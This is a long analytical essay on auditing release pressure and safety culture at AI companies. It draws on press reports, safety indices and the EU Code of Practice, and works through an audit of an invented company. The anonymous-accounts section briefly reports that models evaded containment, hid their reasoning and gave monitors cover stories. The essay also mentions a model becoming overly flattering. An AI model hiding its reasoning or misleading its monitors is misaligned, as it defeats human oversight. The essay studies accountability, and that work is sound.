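An AI company faces a similar choice when a safety test produces a bad result shortly before a model's planned release. It can delay the release, or go ahead and fix the problem later. The people who could object also work for the company, as Boeing's certifiers do. An auditor could look for the same signs of schedule pressure, such as tests completed out of order, exceptions to the company's own rules, and known problems left unfixed at release.

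Aviation auditors have several advantages over auditors of AI companies, however. A 737 has an approved design, so a missing bolt is a violation whatever anyone at Boeing thinks of the risk. Engineers know from decades of accident investigations which small failures lead to large ones. Boeing also can't deliver an airliner without meeting the FAA's certification rules, and five FAA inspectors were assigned to the 737 production program when the Alaska Airlines airplane was in the factory. Even so, the NTSB never found out who had opened the door plug. AI models have no comparable approved design or accident record, so an auditor would first have to establish whether the company had decided which test results would stop a release before it set the release date.

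## Release pressure at AI companies and what outsiders can measure

On November 24, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Four days later, Fortune reported that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew past 5,000 employees and sold shares to the public.

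Outsiders have anonymous accounts, statements from named people, and whatever AI companies publish. They have nothing comparable to the 10,000 internal documents that the panel at Commonwealth Bank could read.

### Anonymous accounts

Mills's sources said that recent models were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that some of the most advanced ones hid their reasoning or produced a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Employees also debated keeping future models for internal use only, and some feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

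Two dozen sources can't show what most employees think. Even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would be about 0.5% of its staff, and some work at neither company. They also chose to talk to a reporter. But perhaps only a few dozen people at each company have watched a containment test fail, and in a survey of all staff their answers would be hard to detect among those from the sales and finance departments.

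Company records could settle some of these claims. For instance, test logs should show whether a model evaded its monitors. The fear that executives will put profits first is a prediction, so an auditor would have to ask about past decisions instead, such as how executives responded the last time a safety team wanted more time before a release.

OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it may slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". In their replies, neither spokesperson disputed that employees have these doubts or named a test result that would stop a release.

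Anthropic's point about internal use matters for an audit because a company can use a model internally long before releasing it. Mills attributes some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. An auditor who examined only public release dates would miss the decision to start using a model internally.

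### Named statements

Several former employees told Nolan (2026), for the Fortune article *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI mainly because they felt its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community. On November 19, 2026, hours before Anthropic's shares began trading, its co-founder and president, Daniela Amodei, described its culture as "safety-first". Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company gave Nolan a less flattering account of how that culture had held up as the company grew. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had sought to create "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision.

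The critics who gave their names were harsher. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organization that sets safety benchmarks, said many researchers believe Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who quit Anthropic in September over safety concerns, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the listing.

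Named critics are more accountable than anonymous ones because they put their reputations at risk. But much of this criticism is about what Anthropic is building, not how it treats a bad test result. A company could run every safety test on time, listen to every objection, and still be building something its critics think nobody should build. An auditor has to separate objections to the technology from evidence about how the company handles test results. When someone resigns, though, the auditor has good reason to interview them about particular decisions.

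Current employees sometimes speak publicly too. In September, according to Mills, Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote on X that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Because the post quoted an essay on the same subject by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, outsiders can learn little from it about what happens to employees who contradict him.

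Anthropic's growth makes its culture harder to measure. When a company of safety researchers hires thousands of people for other jobs, its average survey answers may change even if the people who decide on releases have not. The stock market listing may also have changed incentives. Anthropic's market value closed at about $1.76 trillion on the first day of trading and then fell toward $1 trillion, according to Nolan. Employees who own shares are now reminded daily how much money a disappointing launch could cost them, so an auditor would want to know how many shares each employee owns.

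### What has changed since 2024

Similar complaints were circulating more than two years earlier. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) described a report that the company Gladstone AI had written for the US State Department. Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee worried that an unnamed company had a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. A person with direct knowledge of practices at an unnamed company, possibly the same one, judged that it was gaming its safety tests.

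The second claim is more serious for an auditor. Gladstone warned that a company that knows the test questions in advance can adjust a model superficially until it passes. Wells Fargo's bankers similarly moved money into empty accounts to make them look used. But Gladstone named neither the people nor their companies, so readers can't check the claim or find out whether the practice has stopped.

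The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of nine AI companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, describes resignations from OpenAI over safety concerns and public disputes over the company's exit agreements. Some clauses restricted criticism by former employees, and others threatened their equity. The disputes culminated in a June 2024 "Right-to-Warn" campaign for stronger whistleblower protection.

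By 2026 OpenAI had published a policy on raising concerns that allows anonymous reports. It told the institute that its agreements no longer contain non-disparagement clauses, except where it and an employee have agreed not to disparage each other. Its confidentiality clauses still limit some public disclosures but exempt reports made internally or to regulators. This is an improvement on paper, but an auditor would still want to know how many mutual agreements exist and who signed them, because a company could reserve them for the employees who know most.

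### Models and their safety documents

When AI companies release a new model, they usually publish a model card that describes its abilities, limits and safety tests. Many also publish a safety framework, which explains how they will find and limit catastrophic risks. Outsiders get their best evidence of how these companies behave by comparing the documents with the models' release dates.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. A draft of that framework had also set specific capability limits. Grok 4 exceeded those limits in tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them.

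Google DeepMind's case is milder. The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether the model they released was the same version that had gone through the final safety tests. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind ticked the answer that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. It then explained that the changes were very minor and that the model card summary did not mention them. The detailed report it pointed to covers an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. (The index prints the same reply, Gemini version numbers included, in OpenAI's column, presumably by mistake.)

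OpenAI reported that outside organizations finished testing its model only after it had been used widely inside the company. These testers can still find a problem in time to protect the public, but by then many of the company's teams have been working with the model.

These records don't prove that a deadline caused anything. xAI may have tested Grok 4 thoroughly but considered the paperwork unimportant, which would be a different cultural problem. To distinguish haste from indifference, an outsider could collect the dates of many releases and check whether documents are late more often just after a competitor's launch. The same method would distinguish schedule pressure from inexperience at Boeing.

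### Promises that depend on competitors

Changes to the frameworks are better evidence of competitive pressure, because some companies' rules take competitors into account. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's revised framework allows the company to justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little risk compared with competitors' models. The version of Anthropic's framework they scored said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards was already creating similar risks.

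Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. The Future of Life Institute finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped such pledges. Its reviewers think this encourages a race to the bottom, since each company's standard now depends on what the others do. The companies' serious counterargument is that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the market to a careless one. Anthropic at least explained its reasoning at length, while xAI and Google DeepMind changed their pledges without clear justification.

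Either way, the revisions make an audit harder. An auditor could check whether Anthropic kept its earlier promise to pause, but almost any decision would satisfy a promise to consider what competitors are doing. Boeing's rewording of its safety policy had a similar effect.

Published rules also leave the final decision with executives. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews test results and recommends next steps, but the company's leaders can decide without it. The institute could not tell which body, if any, can halt a release at Google DeepMind independently of executives.

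### Delays and reversals

Companies have sometimes delayed training or limited a release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to allow for more security. Anthropic also withheld its Mythos model, which can find and exploit software flaws without human guidance, from general release. In June 2026 it released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered the company within days to suspend Fable 5 on national security grounds, so the government evidently wanted more caution than the company had shown.

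In 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to its GPT-4o model after finding that the model had become overly flattering. The rollback is evidence that the company can correct a mistake quickly, but a better test before launch might have made it unnecessary.

These examples are evidence that release dates don't always take priority. But the pretraining delay is weaker evidence than it seems, because the spokesperson apparently gave neither the model's name nor the length of the delay. Better security also protects the company's most valuable asset from theft, so a company interested only in profit might have made the same choice. A delay that lost the company revenue and brought no commercial benefit would be better evidence of its priorities.

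Outsiders also don't know how often a company's safety staff asked for a delay, which they need to know to interpret the number of delays. If a company delayed two models in two years, that would be reassuring if its safety staff had asked for two delays, but not if they had asked for fifteen. A company with no delays may have planned its testing well or ignored the results.

### The AI Safety Index

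The Future of Life Institute tries to make such comparisons systematic. It collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, on 37 indicators in six areas, and seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F. The experts did not all grade every area, and each could decide how much weight to give an indicator. The area closest to culture, governance and accountability, has four indicators:

- whether the company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments that put safety ahead of profit
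- how much of its whistleblowing policy the public can see
- how good that policy is, on 29 points drawn mostly from international standards
- its reporting culture and its record with whistleblowers

The institute also emailed each company a survey in April 2026, with 16 questions about whistleblowing and others about testing, internal use and safety teams. Five of the nine companies answered. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition. In the table, the overall score is out of 4.3 and the policy score is out of 10.

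| Company | Overall score | Governance grade | Policy score | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 5.7 | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 5.4 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 5.6 | Yes, without the whistleblowing questions |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 4.7 | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | 0.0 | Yes, without the whistleblowing questions |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | 0.5 | No |
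| xAI | 0.65 | F | 1.0 | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | 0.0 | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | 0.5 | No |

The policy scores of the top three companies are almost identical, although Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy. It scored well because of what it told the institute about its internal policy. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' official reports about themselves and has to assume they are truthful.

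A company can also score low because it discloses little. Mistral says it has a whistleblowing policy and an anonymous channel, but it received almost no points because it has not published the policy and did not answer the survey. Its employees may be better or worse protected than the score suggests.

The institute's detailed scoring checked whether each company regularly publishes measures of how well its whistleblowing system works, such as how long investigations take, how many reports are anonymous and how often retaliation occurs. All nine companies scored zero, which deserves more attention than the averages. Some may keep such figures privately, but unless they publish them, outsiders know only that a channel exists. Employees may still not trust it, as happened at Boeing.

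### Counting whistleblower cases

The fourth indicator comes closest to recording how companies behave. For each company, the institute lists public disputes with employees, restrictive agreements and leaks. This evidence can show that a company's policy score is too high. Meta's policy looked reasonable, but the reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who had written a critical memoir. She faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach.

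But few of the listed cases concern whether a model was safe to release. In one Google DeepMind case, an engineer claimed to have been unfairly dismissed after protesting against military work. In another, a Google sales employee complained about a manager's sexual conduct, and a tribunal dismissed the employee's claims. Retaliation in one part of a company is a bad sign for the rest, but these disputes are little evidence of how Google DeepMind treats its safety testers.

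OpenAI's latest case is more relevant to release pressure. In January 2026, the company fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, saying the executive had engaged in sexual discrimination. The timing is consistent with both retaliation and the company's account, and the public record is not enough to decide between them.

The institute found no reports of whistleblowing or retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. Like an empty hotline log, this could mean that staff had little to report or that they kept quiet, and fewer journalists may be watching these companies. All three received an F for governance, mainly because there was little evidence of any accountability system.

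The institute recommends, as best practice, that a company publish an anonymized survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. It lists no such survey for any of the nine companies. Publishing one would be a step forward, but 70% is a low threshold. A year after the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, 72% of the employees closest to the hazards there gave a favorable answer to a similar question. A company could meet the threshold even if nearly a third of its safety researchers did not say they felt safe speaking up.

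### Scoring risk culture from a document

Stelling and colleagues at the research nonprofit SaferAI took a narrower approach, scoring the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. A framework gets 0% on a criterion if it never mentions the subject, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "may consider". Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%.

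Three criteria concern risk culture: the tone leaders set, risk awareness in daily work, and whether staff can speak up. The table shows xAI's scores, the wording they are based on, and the evidence an auditor would want instead.

| Criterion | Score | Wording in xAI's framework | Evidence of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone from the top | 50% | xAI "seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models" | Decisions in which leaders gave up speed or revenue for safety |
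| Risk culture | 50% | xAI may survey employees on "important future developments in AI" | The questions, the response rate and the answers by team |
| Speak-up culture | 75% | Employees have whistleblower protections, including for reports to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety | The number of reports, what the company did about them, and what happened to the people who made them |

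xAI scored 50% on this criterion for saying that it might ask employees about the future of AI. That question is not about xAI's culture, and the company may never ask it. Anthropic also scored 50%, for "mandatory periodic infosec training". NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also develops AI models, received the top score of 75% for wording about "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work" of its engineers, interviews with engineering teams, and regular safety drills. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less.

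Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They cite Grok 4's missing model card as an example of doing less. Its developer, xAI, has one of the best risk culture scores despite having the clearest broken commitment.

Results also depend on which document the rater reads. OpenAI scored 25% for speak-up culture because its framework did not promise protection from retaliation. But the Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for its anti-retaliation provisions, which it found in the company's separate policy on raising concerns.

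A company could raise its score by hiring a better writer, without changing its practices. Companies outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the frontier had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. The researchers suggest that smaller developers may have practices worth copying, or may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, ranked third overall and scored 90% for speak-up culture. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework.

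### Why the ratings do not measure culture

In Schein's terms, a framework mostly contains stated values. A whistleblowing policy is an artifact, but it was presumably written by lawyers and gives little evidence of what an engineer expects to happen after using it. Boeing could probably have scored well on its written policies before its accidents became public. In the bank, refinery and aircraft cases, investigators learned the most when they compared such documents with material the company had not written for publication: bonus records, test logs, or operators' answers alongside their managers'. Neither rating includes such a comparison from inside an AI company.

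The Future of Life Institute concedes that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue safety culture, which it describes as crucial but hard to measure. It used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its own grades on safety frameworks, so SaferAI's ratings aren't independent support for those grades.

The ratings are most useful to auditors for identifying audit criteria. An auditor can test whether a company kept a firm promise in its framework, but where Stelling and colleagues found only "may" and "as appropriate", a stricter standard has to be agreed on before the audit starts.

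Outsiders who want a behavioral indicator would do better to record dates than to score prose. For each new model, they could note:

- how many days passed between the release and the publication of its safety documents
- whether the company released the version it had tested
- whether it loosened its framework in the preceding weeks
- how long external testers had access, and whether they finished before broad internal use began

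Two companies told the institute how long their external testers had continuous access before a release. Both chose "more than two weeks" from a list that also offered more than three weeks and more than five. If the next survey shows a shorter period for a more capable model, the company should have to explain why. Even complete and accurate dates would not show whether an employee wanted another month of testing but decided not to ask.

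## A culture audit of an AI company, worked through

An internal auditor could ask that employee and also read the messages, test logs and minutes that outsiders never see. This section uses the example of Wrenfield, an invented AI company of 5,000 people. All figures about it are also invented.

The audit committee of Wrenfield's board wants to know whether release dates displace safety work, and asks for a separate engagement to find out, which the IIA would call a targeted audit. The objective is to establish whether Wrenfield shortened or skipped required safety testing to keep a release date, and if so, why. The auditors do not judge whether the models are safe or whether anyone should build them. Wrenfield released ten models in the past year, few enough for the auditors to examine every release rather than a sample.

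### What the EU's code requires

Wrenfield has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that AI companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) covers "systemic risks" from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. Under Measure 8.3, signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for these risks take "a reasoned and balanced approach" to them. The measure lists seven example indicators of such a culture.

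| Indicator in Measure 8.3 | Testable as written? | What an auditor can test, or still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by clearly communicating the safety framework to staff | In part | Auditors can check the communication, but not the tone |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about systemic risk | No | A rule on who must hear a challenge, and by when |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessment | No | A limit on how much of an assessor's pay may depend on launches |
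| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework | In part | The share of staff who must agree, and in which teams |
| Staff actively use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on reports appropriately | In part | Auditors can count reports, but "appropriately" needs a standard and a deadline |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it readily available | Yes | The date of the notice and where staff can find the policy |
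| The company does not retaliate against people who publish information about systemic risks or give it to the authorities | In part | One proven case would fail the test, but no audit can prove there were none |

Only one indicator is fully testable, and it is the easiest to satisfy. The indicators are only examples, so signatories may use others. None of the seven mentions a deadline, and the last one does not clearly protect an engineer who asks a manager for another week.

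Other parts of the chapter are firmer. Under Measure 4.2, a company may proceed with a model's development, release or use only after determining that the systemic risks are acceptable. An appendix requires companies to give evaluation teams enough time, and suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of their key decisions about risk, so the auditors should find records. Signatories must also assess at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, including any departures and the reasons for them. Wrenfield could use the audit for that assessment.

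The auditors should not count every late document as a breach. If the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for these rules, considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company may deliver its full report on a model up to 15 business days late. It must still submit an interim report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The extra time is only for the paperwork, so the company must still finish its risk assessment before launch.

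Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies decide when to stop testing but do not have to disclose this as a decision. Measure 7.2 requires a description of how the company decided to proceed, but a company could describe the final meeting in detail without explaining why testing stopped on day 11. The auditors therefore have to look for that explanation themselves.

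### Who signed, and who enforces it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

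The Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models and require companies to reduce risks. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). For companies that have signed the code, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus on whether they adhere to it.

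The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, which gives employees a route outside their company. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on the next step in October. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). Because incidents are taking up so much attention, Wrenfield's auditors will probably have to proceed before the AI Office explains what a "healthy" risk culture is.

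### Wrenfield's own rules

The auditors therefore take their most precise criteria from the company's published safety framework. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, compared 12 real frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, nine had rules on when to run evaluations, and all 12 had some form of accountability. METR (2025) has also drafted a sample framework based on the EU code, with a section on promoting a healthy risk culture. A company could easily copy that heading, so the auditors look for rules specific enough that someone could break them.

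Wrenfield's invented framework has three:

1. Evaluation teams get at least 20 business days with the final version of each model.
2. They finish every required evaluation before the release committee, a group of five executives, decides on the launch.
3. The committee may approve a release with an unfinished evaluation only if the head of safety has already signed a waiver.

The auditors add a fourth criterion to make the code's vague indicator about challenging decisions testable. It requires that a written request for more testing time reach the release committee before the committee decides. The audit committee agrees to the criterion before the auditors open any files. Staff could not have known about it, so the auditors will treat any failure to meet it as a weakness in the process, not as misconduct.

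### Five indicators from release records

The auditors calculate five behavioral indicators and also compare releases near a rival's launch with the rest. They decide in advance, using public dates, that a release counts as "near" if a rival launched a competing model, or announced a date for one, in the 14 days before Wrenfield's decision. Four of the ten releases meet that definition.

| Indicator | Formula | Four releases near a rival's launch (invented) | Other six releases (invented) |
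|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished in time | Evaluations finished before the decision ÷ evaluations required | 38 ÷ 48 = 79% | 68 ÷ 72 = 94% |
| Testing time lost | (Planned days − actual days) ÷ planned days | 30 ÷ 90 = 33% | 11 ÷ 130 = 8% |
| Delay absorbed by testing | Testing days lost ÷ days the models were late leaving training | 30 ÷ 30 = 100% | 11 ÷ 19 = 58% |
| Waivers per release | Waivers ÷ releases | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5 |
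| Days to close a safety concern | Median days from the first report to a confirmed fix | 26 | 24 |

The third indicator bears most directly on the question. When a model leaves training late, the company can delay the release or shorten testing. Wrenfield's models left training a total of 49 business days late. The company delayed releases by eight days and cut the other 41 from testing.

Each formula can give a misleading result. A manager can hide lost time by rewriting the test plan halfway through, so the auditors use the first approved version. They count an evaluation as finished on the date of its signed analysis, even if the project tracker shows a different date. They count a concern as closed only when someone outside the team has confirmed the fix, and they include open concerns at their current age. Wrenfield's own dashboard shows a median of nine days because it leaves out open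 concerns and accepts each team's word that a concern has been fixed.

To check waivers, the auditors start with the unfinished evaluations and look for a waiver for each, just as an auditor at Boeing would have to start with the removals and look for their records. Of the 14 evaluations, nine had a waiver in time, three had one that the head of safety signed after the decision, and two had none. The five late or missing waivers breach the waiver rule and come from Releases 2, 7 and 8. The teams also had fewer than 20 days with the model on those three releases and three others, which breaches the first rule.

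In each file, the auditors also note the day Wrenfield opened the model to all its employees. For six of the ten models, nobody had recorded by then whether the risks were acceptable. Measure 4.2 covers a company's own use of its models as well as releases, so the auditors make this a separate finding.

### What ten releases can show

The table covers every release last year. Wrenfield lost a third of its testing time when a release fell near a rival's launch and a twelfth otherwise. The auditors can report this without a statistical test. They need one only if they want to claim that the link between lost testing time and rivals' launches is more than luck.

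The ten releases lost 45%, 40%, 35%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 5%, 4%, 0% and 0% of their testing time. The four near a rival's launch rank first, second, fourth and fifth for time lost. If rivals' launches made no difference, any four of the ten would be equally likely to be the "near" ones. Of the 210 ways to choose four releases from ten, only four give rankings at least this extreme, so the probability of such a result by chance is 4 ÷ 210, or about 2%.

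A coarser measure, whether a release had any unfinished evaluations, gives a much weaker result. All four releases near a launch had at least one, compared with three of the other six. By chance alone, all four would fall in the unfinished group 35 times in 210, or one time in six. With so few releases, the auditors should measure days instead of sorting releases into good and bad.

They also can't rule out an effect if they find no difference. Suppose a nearby launch raised the chance of an unfinished evaluation from 30% to 80%. With four releases in one group and six in the other, a standard test at the 5% level would detect this effect only about 22% of the time. Four years of releases would probably be enough to detect it, but by then the staff, the models and the rivals would all have changed.

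The 2% figure would be less reliable if the auditors had tested several indicators. With five unrelated indicators, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed the 5% test by luck. Trying windows of seven, 14 and 30 days would raise that chance further. So the auditors named lost testing time as their main indicator before they saw any data.

Even a strong correlation would not prove that rivals were the cause. Wrenfield may release its most ambitious models at the busiest time of year for releases, and ambitious models are more likely to leave training late. Release 8 lost 35% of its testing time although no rival release was close to it, because Wrenfield had promised the model to a large customer by a certain date. The committee asked about release dates in general, so Release 8 supports its concern as much as the other four do. The auditors will learn more about causes from reading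 the ten files closely than from any statistical test on ten numbers.

### Two release decisions

The auditors choose two decisions to ask about in interviews. Wrenfield went ahead with Release 7, which had the least testing, and postponed Release 4. Including both a release that went ahead and one that was postponed makes it harder for the auditors to find only what they expect. They interview 16 people separately: the eight members of the team that runs the most dangerous tests, the five members of the release committee, and three research managers. They ask about events and compare the answers with the documents, as DNB's examiners do.

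Training for Release 7 finished nine business days late, which cut testing from 20 days to 11. The leader of the evaluation team asked in writing for seven more days. Evaluators at Wrenfield report to research managers, and the manager who received the request replied that the release date was fixed. Seven of the eight evaluators also describe the date as fixed. All five committee members say that nobody asked them for a delay and that they would have considered one.

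Both groups may be telling the truth, because the manager never forwarded the request. The manager says the committee would have refused it. Nobody can know whether that is true, but the auditors can check what happened to similar requests. They find written requests for more time on six of the ten releases. Two reached the committee, which granted the one for Release 4 and refused the one for Release 5. Three managers held back the other four.

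Three managers independently treated a date as immovable, which is good evidence of a behavioral pattern. The IIA defines such a pattern as behavior that recurs, as opposed to a one-off. If one person had stopped all four requests, Wrenfield might simply have a difficult manager.

Release 4 was also nine days late, and the committee postponed its launch by eight days. This shows that Wrenfield can postpone a launch. But no rival was about to launch, and according to the minutes the main customer wasn't ready either, so the delay did the company very little harm.

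### The survey and the team of eight

The auditors send all 5,000 employees a short anonymous survey. One statement reads, "People in my area can ask for more testing time without hurting their careers." Of the 3,500 who answer, 81% agree. The share of all employees who agree could be from 57% to 87%, depending on what the other 1,500 think. However, most of those who answered have never tested a model and can only be reporting the company's reputation.

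The eight evaluators' answers matter most, but the auditors have promised not to report on any group smaller than ten. They could combine the eight with 40 infrastructure engineers. If two evaluators and 36 engineers agree with the statement, the combined result is 38 out of 48, or 79%, which would hide the evaluators' fear. If Wrenfield also published the engineers' result separately, anyone could subtract 36 from 38 and learn that only two evaluators had agreed.

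Lowering the minimum to eight would not help. If all eight disagreed, their manager would know what each of them had said. The percentages would also be unstable, because one person's answer would change them by 12.5 points.

A better solution is to group people by what they do. Across several departments, 64 employees ran or reviewed a required evaluation during the year, including the eight. The auditors define this group before the survey and don't publish results for any smaller group within it. Of the 64, 52 answer, and 21 of those (40%) agree that people can safely ask for more time. Even if all 12 who did not answer had agreed, the share would have been only 52%. That is below the lowest possible figure for the whole company, so missing answers can't explain the gap between this group and the company.

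The auditors also interview each of the eight team members individually, to ask for details that a survey can't provide. These interviews aren't anonymous, and the auditors must say so at the start. They can promise only to keep names out of the report. Colleagues in a team this small may still recognize an anecdote, so the auditors use one only if a document supports it.

### Bonuses, shares and promotions

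Committee members and research managers have an annual target bonus of $300,000. Of this, $120,000 (40%) depends on launching on the planned date and $30,000 (10%) on safety. The bonus plan reduces the safety part after any breach of the framework. The auditors found breaches on six releases, but everyone received the safety part in full. The manager who kept the request for Release 7 to himself was also protecting part of his own bonus.

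Shares matter more than bonuses because the same people hold an average of $15 million in Wrenfield stock. At that average, a 1% change in the share price is worth $150,000, or five times the entire safety bonus. Shares could also make them more careful, since a disaster would wipe out far more than 1%. But investors see a late launch immediately and learn about a skipped test only if something goes wrong.

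The auditors then compare the 14 people who signed the six requests for more time with 56 colleagues of the same rank and function, including people who have since left. Bonuses and new share grants differ by less than 3%. One of the 14 received a promotion (7%), compared with 11 of the 56 (20%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four, so it is only weak evidence that signers were penalized. The IIA counts preferred assignments among the incentives that shape behavior, so the auditors compare those too and find no clear difference.

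How to treat an unclear result depends on who has the burden of proof. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to show that they keep risks acceptably low, with safety culture as part of the evidence. By that standard, Wrenfield would have to show that asking for a delay is safe, and it has not. But internal auditors must base their conclusions on the evidence, so they report the figures, call them inconclusive, and recommend that the company repeat the comparison every year.

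### Where the sources disagree

| Source | Result (invented) | Do release dates displace testing? |
|---|---|---|
| Test records | Testing lost 41 of 220 planned days, and 14 of 120 evaluations were unfinished | Yes |
| Safety concerns | Median of 26 days to close near a rival's launch, 24 otherwise | No sign of it |
| Survey of all staff | 81% say people can safely ask for more time | No |
| Survey of people who test models | 40% say so | Yes |
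| Evaluators' interviews | Seven of eight say Release 7's date was fixed | Yes |
| Release committee's interviews | All five members say they would have considered a delay | No |
| Release 4 | The committee postponed it by eight days | No |
| Bonus plan | 40% for punctual launches, 10% for safety, and no deductions for breaches | It gives people a reason |
| Promotions | 1 of 14 people who asked for time, 11 of 56 colleagues | Unclear |

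The rows deserve different weights, so counting them would be a mistake. The test records deserve the most weight because the systems that run the evaluations created them automatically, long before anyone planned an audit. The evaluators' interviews and the survey of people who test models partly come from the same eight people, so they are not fully independent. The survey of all staff has the most respondents but mostly measures the opinions of people who were not there.

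The evaluators left 14 evaluations unfinished, 12 of them for the five releases that lost at least a fifth of their testing time. This counts against the one serious rival explanation of the records, which is that the evaluators asked for more time than they needed and Wrenfield lost only spare days. If that were so, they should have finished their evaluations anyway.

The remaining disagreements are easier to reconcile. The committee was willing to consider delays, but this did little good because four of six requests never reached it. Release 4 shows that Wrenfield moves a date when the delay does the company little harm. Concerns took about as long to close near a rival's launch as at other times, possibly because a separate team handles them on a schedule that doesn't depend on releases. The auditors report this consistency as a point in the company's favor.

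They also ask what the teams found when completing the unfinished evaluations after launch. Thirteen raised no new problem. The other, for Release 7, showed that the model's hacking ability had passed the level at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. Wrenfield added those safeguards 16 days after launch. The finding would stand without this result, because a team that skips a test doesn't know whether the model would have passed.

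### The finding and the conclusion

Wrenfield's auditors write up the main finding as follows.

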